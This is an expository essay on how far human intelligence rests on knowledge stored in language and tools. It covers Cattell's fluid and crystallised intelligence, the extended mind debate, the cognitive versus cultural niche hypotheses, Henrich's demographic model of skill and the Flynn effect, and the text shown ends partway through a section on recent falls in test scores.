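# How Much of Human Intelligence Is Knowledge Stored in Language and Tools

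## The question and its terms

People solve problems using a cultural inheritance, meaning the knowledge, words, methods and tools they receive from others, whether they keep it in memory, in texts or in objects. Psychologists usually treat intelligence as a property of individuals and measure it by giving each person questions to answer alone, but people draw on their inheritance even then. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have all studied how much of what looks like individual intelligence comes from that inheritance, and how much from reasoning each person does afresh. The question has recently become a practical one too, because language models, the AI systems that learn first by predicting text, start from the written part of the same inheritance.

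An educated adult can multiply 347 by 957 in a minute or two with pencil and paper. She writes one number above the other, multiplies 347 by 7, by 50 and by 900, and adds the results (2,429, 17,350 and 312,300) to get 332,079. Few people can do this in their heads. *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) uses the same example and explains that without paper she has to remember each carried digit while working out the next product, keep the tens apart from the hundreds, and remember how far she has got. On paper, she can line up the digits by eye and read the rest off the page.

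Much of what she uses came from other people. She did not invent the ten digits, the rule that a digit's place fixes its value, or the method of partial products. She learned the multiplication table by heart from people who had learned it the same way. If she had grown up with Roman numerals, she would have to multiply CCCXLVII by CMLVII, with no columns to line up. She herself contributes attention, the ability to follow a long procedure in order, and perhaps the sense that 33,207 would be far too small an answer. These abilities are substantial, since a chimpanzee would be very hard to teach the same method.

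### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychology's nearest terms for the two parts come from Raymond Cattell, who wanted an intelligence test that schooling and social class could not distort. In a 1943 article on testing adults he divided adult mental capacity in two. Fluid ability was a "general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", a fundament being any of the things one relates. Crystallised ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which fluid ability had originally built up but which now worked without fresh insight. In plainer modern terms, fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems with little help from prior knowledge, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and practised skill a person has acquired and can apply. (People who study AI systems have since borrowed both words,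 with definitions of their own.)

A typical fluid item is a grid of nine figures with the last one missing. Each row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, and the shading might get darker from left to right. The test-taker must find both rules and pick the figure that fits. In a typical crystallised item, the test-taker defines a word or recalls a fact. One of the Wechsler tests for children used to include a question about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

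Most problems outside a test can be approached with either fluid or crystallized intelligence. John Horn, Cattell's student and later his collaborator, gave the example of a hospital with 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra calls the number of one-legged patients *x*, adds their *x* shoes to the 100 − *x* shoes worn by the rest (half of whom wear two each), and gets 100. Horn imagined a boy too young for algebra who notices that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so the answer must be 100. The boy relies on fluid intelligence, but he also uses counting, halving and the idea of an average, which he had to learn.

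Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reconstructs from letters how much Cattell's distinction owed to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. Between 1937 and 1939 Hebb tested patients whose brains the surgeon Wilder Penfield had operated on to stop epileptic seizures, and found that the operations hardly affected their scores on standard tests. One 27-year-old man lost both frontal lobes, and his IQ went from 83 to 94. Practice may account for some of the rise, and Hebb and Penfield concluded that the tests were missing the damage. Hebb came to think that an adult's score rests partly on "a store of solutions, so to speak, for common problems", which intellectual power builds up in youth and which can remain after that power declines. He explained this to Cattell in September 1941, in conversation and in a conference talk. When Cattell sent him a draft a few weeks later, Hebb replied that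 it duplicated his own hypothesis in other words. In the printed article, Cattell credits Hebb with two thirds of the theory.

The best-known reason for distinguishing the two abilities is that they change differently with age. Both grow in childhood. Then, according to Macmillan's *Stability or Change?*, a textbook chapter on ageing, fluid ability declines from the twenties and thirties, slowly until about 75 and faster afterwards, while crystallised ability keeps rising into old age. Horn added that measures of fluid intelligence are also more sensitive to brain damage. *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2018) points out that some of the measured decline may just be slowness, since most fluid tests have a time limit.

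Stored knowledge also needs something that can use it. The psychologist Susan Kemper read diaries that people in Kansas had kept for forty or fifty years in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. As the writers aged, the range of words they used shrank only a little, but they could no longer assemble those words into sentences as long and grammatically complex as the ones they wrote when young.

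According to Cattell's investment theory, children use fluid ability to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallised ability. In his letter to Hebb, Cattell compared crystallised ability to a dead coral formation, whose outline shows how far the living growth once reached. A child who is quick at seeing relations will need to hear a new word fewer times before she understands it, so her vocabulary at forty reflects both how quick she was and how much she heard and read. Tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) found that fluid ability did not significantly predict later gains in crystallised ability among 341 German pupils.

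Horn kept adding abilities to the original pair and had nine or ten by 1991. John Carroll, an American psychologist, re-analysed 461 sets of test data and arrived at a similar list. Other researchers merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which most of the major intelligence tests now draw on. *More than just 1 g* describes the model's usual form, which has three levels. The top level is *g*, the general factor, a statistical summary of the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The middle level contains the broad abilities, and the bottom level contains a large number of narrow ones. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, short-term memory, processing speed, visual processing and several more. Reading and writing also count as a broad ability, although nobody had it before people invented writing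 some five thousand years ago.

Researchers still disagree about how mental abilities are organised. Horn never accepted *g*, but Carroll thought the evidence for it was overwhelming. Ghisletta and Lecerf report a further objection, that fluid scores are nearly identical to *g*, and crystallised scores then add little to explaining why people's results differ. This objection concerns differences between people and leaves open how much knowledge contributes to what all of them can do.

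### From one person's memory to a library

Cattell's terms describe what is inside one person. In his scheme, the method of partial products belongs to the crystallised intelligence of whoever has learned it. She used her fluid ability only to learn the method, not to invent it, although his coral image suggests that her fluid ability built it. Newton and Leibniz needed years of hard thought to work out the calculus. Students now learn it from a textbook in weeks, and on a mathematics test it counts as their own. Nearly everything in Hebb's "store of solutions" was likewise worked out by other people.

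Stored knowledge doesn't have to be in anyone's memory either. Before there were calculators, a clerk could multiply 347 by 957 with a printed table of logarithms. He looked up 2.5403 and 2.9809, added them to get 5.5212, and looked up the number with that logarithm, which is a little over 332,000. Whoever computed the table had done the hard part long before. The table is an artefact, which here means a made object that stores or does part of the work of solving a problem. Neither a fluid test nor a vocabulary test would measure what the table contributes, because it is outside the clerk.

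Some philosophers would say that thinking can happen partly outside the head. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) propose that if part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a slot. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit, so under the proposed rule, pressing it is part of their reasoning.

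Their better-known example concerns memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that the notebook entry was part of his belief. A twin of Otto with an identical body and brain but "51st Street" in his notebook would have a different belief and walk to a different place.

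Clark and Chalmers see some merit in the objection that a notebook can get lost, and that the real mind is whatever a person can bring to any task anywhere. But they answer that brains also fail, when people are asleep or drunk, and that what matters is whether the resource is reliably there when its owner needs it. Otto's notebook meets their conditions because he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically once he has found it. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. A library of books he has never opened meets none of these conditions, and Clark and Chalmers expect the Internet to fail several of them for most people. So even if we accept their whole argument, most of the cultural inheritance remains outside any single mind.

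In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reject the view that tools can be part of thinking. They mock the idea that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. In their view the brain thinks and the pencil helps, much as arm muscles contract and lopping shears do not, although they cut the branch together. They agree that thinking could in principle extend beyond the skull, just as some spiders digest prey outside their own bodies by injecting enzymes into it. But they argue that a thought must have a meaning that does not depend on anyone's agreement, and marks on paper have meaning only by convention. They also object that if producing the right behaviour were enough, a gigantic look-up table would count as a mind.

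Behind the joke is a serious objection that using a store of knowledge is not the same as being intelligent. The clerk with his logarithms may have no idea why the method works. But the objection also applies to knowledge held in memory. A woman who says "forty-nine" when she sees 7 × 7 is recalling what a teacher taught her when she was eight, not reasoning. Cattell himself defined crystallised ability as operating without insight. If using stored knowledge does not count as intelligence, we would have to exclude much of what intelligence tests now score, including vocabulary.

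The dispute is largely about where to apply the words "mind" and "cognition", and much of the evidence on human abilities can be interpreted without settling it. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part lowers a person's competence, just as losing part of the brain would. Adams and Aizawa can accept this, and they say outright that tools matter a great deal to our mental lives. Researchers can measure how much competence drops.

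### Three different questions

"How much of intelligence is inherited knowledge?" can mean at least three things: why some people solve more problems than others, why humans solve more than other animals do, or why people alive now can do things nobody could do ten thousand years ago. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Mental tests are mainly evidence about the first. Researchers derive fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence and *g* from statistics on differences between people, and these cannot show the effect of anything that everyone in the sample shares. In an invented example, five people score 95, 97, 100, 103 and 105 on a test, and each owes 90 of those points to a language, a number system and schooling that they all share. The mean is 100, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 13.6. Without the shared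 culture, the scores would fall to 5, 7, 10, 13 and 15, but the variance would still be 13.6. The culture therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the average score and none of the variation between these people.

If the 90 points came instead from features of the brain that every healthy human has and no chimpanzee has, those features would also explain none of the variation between people. Knowing why Anna outscores Ben is therefore not enough to determine whether our species owes its success to its brains or to its stored knowledge.

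Culture can explain differences between people who do not share it, such as those who went to school and those who did not. A comparison within one classroom misses the contribution of shared culture, while a comparison across time misses the contribution of the brain. If ten thousand years is too short for human brains to have changed much, comparing people now with people then holds ability roughly fixed and lets culture vary. Culture will therefore explain nearly all the difference, however much the brain contributes to intelligence in both periods.

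### Why a share needs a comparison

In the last example, culture added 90 points to everyone's score, whatever their ability. Real ability and knowledge probably do not combine like that. A printed table of logarithms is no use to a chimpanzee, and even the cleverest person alive could not do large multiplications without numerals. In the second invented example, below, ability and knowledge are each worth little without the other. The figures are the number of problems solved out of a long list.

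| | Without human culture | With human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Without human ability | 1 | 2 |
| With human ability | 3 | 100 |

The score rises by 99 problems from the top left corner of the table to the bottom right, and whichever ingredient is added last seems to account for nearly all of that gain. If ability is added first, it raises the score from 1 to 3, and culture then raises it from 3 to 100, so culture accounts for 97 of the 99 problems, or 98 per cent. If culture is added first, it raises the score from 1 to 2, and ability then raises it from 2 to 100, so ability accounts for 98 problems, or 99 per cent.

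Averaging the two orders gives ability 50 problems and culture 49. This split comes out close to even whenever neither does much alone, so it tells us little about either one. A more informative breakdown starts from the 1 problem solved with neither, then adds 2 for ability alone and 1 for culture alone. The remaining 96 are solved only when the two are together, so they can't be credited to either one separately.

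If the bottom right cell held 4 instead of 100, though, ability would add 2 and culture 1 in either order, and we could sensibly say that ability accounted for two thirds of the gain. So whether shares mean anything depends on how strongly the effect of each ingredient depends on the other, which is an empirical question we can't settle with invented numbers.

Nobody can fill in the real table, but some people and animals come close to its corners. An educated adult belongs at the bottom right, and a wild ape somewhere near the top left. An ape raised in a human household, among human tools and words, comes close to the top right. The bottom left is the hardest to observe, because a child who received nothing from other people would suffer in many ways besides lacking methods and tools, but adults who lost or never had some particular part of the inheritance give a partial view of it. A writer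 who compares the educated adult with people lacking that inheritance, along the bottom row, will attribute almost all of the difference in ability to culture, while one who compares the same adult with the household ape, down the right-hand column, will attribute it to the human brain. Both can be correct, and they disagree only if each gives a percentage without saying what was taken away and what was left in place.

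## Two theories of human ability: reasoning and cultural inheritance

Humans live across a wider range of the Earth than any other land vertebrate. Most of the spread took about 60,000 years, which is too short for genetic change to explain much of how people adapted. People on the Arctic coast and in the Kalahari live by quite different methods, each suited to the place. Evolutionary theorists agree on this but disagree about where the methods come from.

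According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, humans succeed mainly because individuals reason about causes and improvise solutions. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, they succeed mainly because they learn from one another and accumulate solutions that few of them understand. Both hypotheses address why humans do more than other animals, not why one person outscores another.

### The case for reasoning

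Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that benefits from not being eaten. Plants defend themselves with poisons, and prey animals with speed or armour. Over many generations, the animals that eat them evolve stronger livers and faster legs. In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore suggested that humans gained an advantage in this contest by thinking. Pinker develops the idea in *The cognitive niche* (2010), arguing that people have simple mental models of how objects, living things and other people behave, and can use them to imagine what an action would do. They can therefore invent a snare, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within a lifetime, while the species they eat can respond only by natural selection, which takes far longer.

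Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth. They burned crust from old termite nests at the entrance, because it smoulders slowly with thick smoke, and found the other exits by watching where the smoke came out. They dug several holes by guesswork and missed the animal. Then one man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. Pinker describes the reasoning behind the catch as "some passed down from earlier generations, some improvised on the spot". The vine trick seems improvised, but an outsider can't tell from one hunt whether the man had just thought of it or had learned it from someone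 older.

Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*, call this ability improvisational intelligence. They contrast it with dedicated intelligence, which evolved to solve one fixed kind of problem. Bison use dedicated intelligence to choose grass, and they all do it in much the same way. A !Kung San hunter in southern Africa tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Evolution could not have prepared him for that beetle, so he has to combine facts that hold only in his own area and for part of the year. Because the same facts would mislead him elsewhere or in another season, Barrett and colleagues think the mind also needs machinery for tracking when a piece of knowledge applies. They also think improvisation has to rest on many dedicated systems, such as those for understanding the mechanics of objects or other people's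 intentions, rather than on an all-purpose reasoner that starts from nothing. These systems steer thought away from useless combinations, and without them a person would never finish trying every combination of everything he knew.

In this account, culture and language are aids to reasoning. Pinker points out that a man who teaches someone to fish keeps his skill, whereas he would lose a fish by giving it away. With language, passing on a piece of know-how takes only a few seconds. Barrett and colleagues add that sharing spreads the effort of making a discovery over everyone who uses it, often for generations. Without such sharing, they argue, the benefits of improvisational intelligence might not have outweighed the effort it takes.

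### The case for inheritance

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply in *The cultural niche* that people may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is nearly smart enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. They imagine the reader stranded on an Arctic beach in November and list what he would have to invent before he froze or starved, from waterproof stitching to a lamp that burns seal fat. They argue that even experts don't understand in detail why such things work.

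Boyd and colleagues also compare species. Chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys can't, and monkeys reason far better than opossums, yet none of these animals lives in anything like the range of places that humans do. Reasoning ability varies by degrees across species, whereas human cultural learning differs greatly from that of even our closest relatives. They conclude that cultural learning better explains the human range. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because reasoning might help a species live in new habitats only above some level that humans alone have reached.

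Each side accepts part of the other's case. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. Barrett and colleagues, citing Richerson and Boyd, accept that human knowledge accumulates like a ratchet. Pinker says that the Inuit owe their ability to live in the far north much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to any change in their bodies. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond what we ordinarily call history.

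The two hypotheses differ most sharply on whether people understand why their methods work. The cognitive niche hypothesis predicts that somebody worked out why a method was better than the alternatives and passed on the explanation with it, while the cultural niche hypothesis predicts that people will often use good methods without knowing why they work. Boyd and colleagues give the example of food taboos in Fiji, which keep pregnant and nursing women from eating the kinds of fish most likely to poison them. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

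This is good evidence about how people pass the taboos on, but weaker evidence about how the taboos began, because someone may have noticed the poisonings long ago and later generations may have forgotten the explanation. To separate the two hypotheses, a researcher would need to watch a method improve and check at each step what its users understood.

Other evidence fits both theories. Pinker cites figures showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. He concludes that hunting depends on knowledge, which Boyd and colleagues would be unlikely to dispute. He also predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language and social life will show signs of natural selection in the human line. But those genes would show the same signs if culture favoured brains that were good at learning, as Boyd and colleagues believe.

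### Why copying alone may not help

Boyd and colleagues say Barrett and colleagues are mistaken to reason that because learning from others takes little effort, it makes a population better adapted. Their objection goes back to *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988), which imagines a species called the snerdwump. Its environment is always in one of two states, and a different behaviour suits each. In the example Rogers plots, a snerdwump that behaves correctly has a fitness (roughly, success in leaving offspring) of 2, and one that behaves wrongly has a fitness of 0. Some snerdwumps are learners, who study the environment and always behave correctly, but the effort reduces their fitness by 0.9, to 1.1. The others are copiers, who do whatever a random member of the previous generation did. Copying itself does not reduce their fitness. In each generation there is an 80 per cent chance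 of an upheaval, after which either state is equally likely.

The first copier does well because everyone she might copy is a learner. If there has been no upheaval, which has probability 0.2, she is right and has a fitness of 2. If there has been one, which has probability 0.8, she is right half the time and has an average fitness of 1. Her expected fitness is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which is higher than the learners' 1.1, so copiers multiply.

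As copiers multiply, however, more of them copy other copiers, whose information is older. If everyone copied, nobody would be checking the environment, the information would be worthless, and average fitness would fall to 1. The population settles at about 56 per cent copiers, where copiers and learners do equally well. Everyone then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as before anyone copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox, because copying spreads by benefiting each copier at first but leaves the population no better off.

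The paradox depends on the environment changing. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates a similar population, shows that if the environment never changes, copiers take over almost completely and average fitness rises. The paradox also depends on individuals copying without checking whether the behaviour works. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) propose a strategy of copying first and learning for oneself only if the result is unsatisfactory. If all snerdwumps did this, and could tell whether a behaviour was working without losing any fitness, they would all end up behaving correctly. They would lose 0.9 in fitness to individual learning only when the environment had switched since the last generation, which happens 40 per cent of the time, so their average fitness would be 2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.64.

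Boyd and colleagues describe another kind of selectiveness, in which individuals trust their own evidence when it is clear and copy others when it isn't. A hunter who happens to see a wounded polar bear make a particular track learns something reliable with almost no effort, while hunters who weren't there do better to copy him. In the researchers' models, this strategy raises average fitness. If clear evidence is rare, most individuals come to copy most of the time, even when their own observations suggest a different choice.

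Both remedies require some individual judgement. The critical copier has to notice when something has failed, and Boyd's hunter has to tell good evidence from bad. These tasks take some intelligence, though much less than working out how to live in the Arctic. Since Barrett and colleagues never supposed that people copy blindly, the paradox is better read as correcting their argument about cost than as refuting the cognitive niche hypothesis.

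### How improvements accumulate

Selective copying can also produce cumulative culture, which builds up over generations until it contains things no one person could have invented alone. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, an archer who can copy his elders starts with the bow design they had reached, while one who cannot copy has to start from a first guess supplied by his genes, and his improvements are lost when he dies.

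From there, small changes are more likely to help than large ones. Suppose that the ideal length is 100 centimetres and his bow is 90. A random change of one centimetre, up or down, improves the bow half the time, while a change of 25 centimetres always makes it worse, because it gives either 65 or 115. Real bows also vary in width, taper and curvature, so a large change would have to be right in several respects at once, which is why improving a decent bow is much easier than designing one from scratch.

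The next step is to keep the changes that work. A young man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. His uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait in the sinew that strengthens its back. The young man copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If he understood this, he could copy the plait alone. But as long as bows with that plait tend to shoot farther, and people tend to copy the bows that shoot farthest, the plait will spread without anyone knowing what it does.

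Finally, people combine what they copy. Someone might copy the shape of his bow from the best bow-maker in his community and the plait from the best hunter in a neighboring community. The result could be better than any bow of the previous generation, even though nobody has invented anything.

The keel of the Greenland kayak is a real example of these steps. Inuit hunters there could not use guns from a kayak because it veered off course while they picked up the gun and aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't work. He then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because he was successful. Their plates were crude, so they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and the plates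 turned out to keep the kayak straight there. Fifty years of small improvements followed.

Boyd and colleagues tell this story to show how little insight a useful invention needs. But Reimer identified the problem, tried one solution, dropped it, and borrowed another from a different kind of boat, as Pinker would expect. Accident and copying then completed the invention he had begun by reasoning.

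### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put this process into an equation to explain why the people of Tasmania had simpler tools than their ancestors. In the model, everyone in a population has a score for some skill, such as making nets. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, and their most common score is lower than that person's by an amount *a*. Their scores also vary, and *b* measures the spread. Henrich assumed that the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a learner occasionally does better than the teacher through luck or a successful experiment. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, explains that a larger *a* moves the whole curve down, so fewer learners match their teacher.

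The derivation uses two facts about this curve. Its average is 0.577*b* above its peak. The best of *N* scores drawn from it is on average *b* ln *N* above the average score, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The older generation's scores have the same spread, so its best member is *b* ln *N* above its average. If everyone copied her perfectly, average skill would rise by that amount. But the learners' average is 0.577*b* above their most common score, which is itself *a* below hers, so on average they differ from her by −*a* + 0.577*b*. Adding the gain and the loss gives

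change in average skill = *b* ln *N* − *a* + 0.577*b* = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows if this is positive, which means that *N* must be larger than *e* raised to the power (*a*/*b* − 0.577). When *a* is seven times *b*, the threshold is about 616 learners. At that ratio only about one learner in 1,100 outdoes the teacher, so a small group will usually go a whole generation without one. The threshold rises steeply as a skill gets harder to copy:

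| Ratio of loss to spread (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed for skill to grow |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, as in one of Henrich's illustrations, a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from improving by 0.87*b* per generation to declining by 0.52*b*. A skill with a ratio of 6 keeps improving, but more slowly. A population could therefore lose its hardest crafts while improving its simple ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

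When learners make very different mistakes, the spread *b* is large and the skill needs fewer people to sustain it, because some of the mistakes turn out to be improvements and selective copying preserves them.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute several of the assumptions, including that everyone copies the best person. Many field studies find that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or do whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears. Henrich had found that if learners copy the best person some of the time and their parents otherwise, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. His equation includes no loss in copying parents, and adding one would raise the threshold somewhat. The model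 therefore requires only some people to seek out the best net-maker, but it is hard to establish whether they did in any particular ancient society.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to defining a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. Other researchers define complexity by the number of parts in a tool, or by how much those parts depend on one another. With the second definition, population size matters only under some conditions. *Cultural evolution* (2024), a review of the field's theory, reports a broader concern among researchers that they use terms such as "cumulative culture" in ways that are hard to test.

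Another objection is that people can respond to a loss of skill. If fishermen who used to net 100 fish a day now catch only 90, in Henrich's account they switch to something simpler, such as a hand line. Vaesen and colleagues reply that the fishermen might instead practise more, trade for food, or accept the 90 because there are fewer people to feed.

The result also depends on the long upper tail of the Gumbel curve. With a normal curve, outstanding learners are rarer and each increase in population helps less. Henrich got the same pattern with the logistic curve, but its upper tail is just as long, so this was not a demanding test. The exact figure of 616 therefore means little. The more durable idea is that skills decline when people copy them imperfectly, and that a larger pool of learners can make up for this if some of them can recognise and copy whoever is best.

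### The collective brain

The *N* in Henrich's equation counts everyone who can learn from the same experts, who may live in several bands or villages. This leads to the idea of the collective brain, a population seen as one system that stores and recombines ideas, and whose output depends on its size and connections. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation, in response to Pinker's 1997 claim that invention happens when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Recombination would explain why different people so often arrive at the same invention separately, as with calculus and the telephone.

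Population size should matter for recombination because the number of possible pairs of ideas grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most pairs will be useless, but someone in a large, well-connected population comes across more of the useful ones, so the same person will look more creative there than in an isolated village.

More connection is not always better, though. If everyone hears of the first workable solution at once, they may all improve that one and abandon others that would have turned out better. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900 and largely vanished after Henry Ford's cheap petrol Model T appeared in 1908. In their models, an intermediate level of connection works best, where groups have time to develop their own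 solutions but can still borrow from one another.

The term "collective brain" can mislead, because a group does not think as a person does and individual thought still matters. Someone has to notice that two ideas fit together, and the theory adds that the chance of noticing depends heavily on which ideas have reached that person.

### Did culture build the brain?

According to the cultural brain hypothesis, the human brain is partly a product of culture. When there is more useful knowledge to learn from others, individuals who can learn and store more of it leave more offspring, so brains grow larger over generations. Larger brains can hold more knowledge, which gives the next generation more to learn. Muthukrishna and three colleagues built a computer model of this loop in 2018. As Henrich and Muthukrishna summarise it, the model shows how brain size, knowledge and the length of childhood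 could have increased together, even though bigger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous.

Henrich and Muthukrishna go further and say that the roughly 56 billion neurons our ancestors gained over two million years were "for" learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving problems alone. A model of this kind can show only that the loop could have driven the growth. Even if it did, the resulting brain may be good at more than learning from others. Someone who can take in a long procedure, keep its steps in order and grasp what the teacher is trying to do has much of what she needs to plan one of her own.

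*The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that human abilities such as teaching and understanding other minds became stronger because our ancestors already depended on passing knowledge on. Researchers have often argued the reverse, that these special abilities explain human culture, but the paper points out that other species have most of them to a lesser degree.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture an even larger role. She argues that some ways of thinking that look innate, including imitation and the ability to read other people's minds, are "cognitive gadgets" that children acquire from the people around them. The clearest case is reading, which feels effortless to a practised adult but is too recent to be innate. Heyes thinks imitation develops in a similar way. To copy a gesture, children have to connect how a movement looks with how it feels to make it, and they can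 learn this by watching their own hands and by having adults imitate them. In this account, genes supply a friendlier temperament, an interest in faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory, and culture supplies the rest.

Boyd and colleagues, by contrast, treat the tendency to copy successful people as part of an evolved psychology. Scott-Phillips (2022) doubts that they have shown this, since people can tend to do something without having evolved to do it. He puts more weight on the flexibility of human communication. The disagreement affects what counts as inheritance, because if Heyes is right, a child who copies her mother's knot has learned both the knot and part of her ability to copy it from other people.

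The cultural brain hypothesis largely makes "culture or brains" a false choice when explaining how humans came to differ from other apes. If culture and brains each drove the growth of the other, neither can be given a separate share of the credit, much as the 96 problems in the earlier example could not be credited to ability or culture alone. But the hypothesis leaves open how people solve problems now, with the brains they have. An Inuit hunter may owe the size of his brain to two million years of learning from others, and his harpoon to his grandfather, and still have worked out a better barb by himself. We can't determine whether he did from the history of his brain.

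## Evidence from mental tests and schooling

Psychologists can use mental tests to look for fresh reasoning in living people. Cattell hoped that the right kind of puzzle would show how well people think, regardless of what they had learned. The best-known attempt is Raven's Progressive Matrices, published by the British psychologist John Raven in 1938. It uses patterns instead of words or numbers.

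An invented item in the same style has a three-by-three grid of boxes, with the last one empty. In the top row, the first box contains a circle and a vertical line, the second contains a circle and a horizontal line, and the third contains the two lines without the circle. The middle row works the same way with other shapes. In the bottom row, the first box contains a triangle and a dot, and the second contains a triangle and a star. The answer is a dot and a star, because the third box in each row contains only the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two.

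Solving this problem takes no knowledge of facts, but the test-taker has to expect a rule and treat a circle as a token that can vanish when it meets another circle, which real objects never do. If people learn these habits from their surroundings, the test partly measures culture, and average scores could change much faster than genes do.

### A century of rising scores

Publishers reset the average IQ to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides any general improvement. Researchers can detect it by giving the same people an old version and a new one, or by giving successive generations the same test. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, used both methods in the 1980s and found large gains in many countries, now known as the Flynn effect.

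Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. The gains differed by type of test:

| Type of test | Average gain per decade (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Fluid | 4.1 |
| Spatial (turning shapes in the mind) | 3.0 |
| Full-scale (a mixture) | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | 2.1 |

Scores rose about twice as fast on the tests that are supposed to depend least on learning. According to Lancaster University's *Flynn effect*, gains were highest on tests such as Raven's, and overall gains reached about 20 points in one generation in Belgium, the Netherlands and Israel.

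Scores on tests of fluid intelligence rose by about 36 IQ points between 1924 and 2013. An average person in 1924 would therefore score about 64 by 2013 standards, which, taken literally, is low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Yet people in 1924 ran railways and governments. Either they were much less able than their great-grandchildren in ways that barely showed in daily life, or the tests measure something narrower than the ability to cope with new problems.

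Flynn preferred the second explanation. He thought, for example, that someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common would probably have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas people today say that both are mammals. The first answer is true, and more useful to a hunter, but it earns no credit on the test. Flynn argued that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract classes and to reason about cases unrelated to their own lives. He called this wearing "scientific spectacles", and people used to thinking this way find it natural to look for a rule among meaningless shapes.

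Henrich and Muthukrishna would count such habits as part of cultural inheritance. In their account, culture gives people counting systems and fractions, and also shapes what they consider a good reason.

But some of the rise probably has other causes. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but by only 0.21 during the second, which might reflect hunger and stress. Other researchers have found gains in infants, who have not been to school. Better food and medicine are products of culture too, but they improve the brain without teaching people any methods. People also seem to guess more often on multiple-choice tests than they used to, which raises scores without improving thinking. Television and computers are less likely causes, because scores were already rising quickly in the 1920s, and scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points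 a year between 1984 and 1998 with little of either.

### The recent reversals

The gains have slowed since the 1980s, and in some countries scores have fallen. Norway has unusually good records because its armed forces have given young men the same test of figure matrices, word similarities and arithmetic since the 1950s. Scores peaked in 1993, according to a summary by RiotIQ, a testing website. Since then the matrix scores have held steady while the other two have dropped, and arithmetic is now below its 1957 level.

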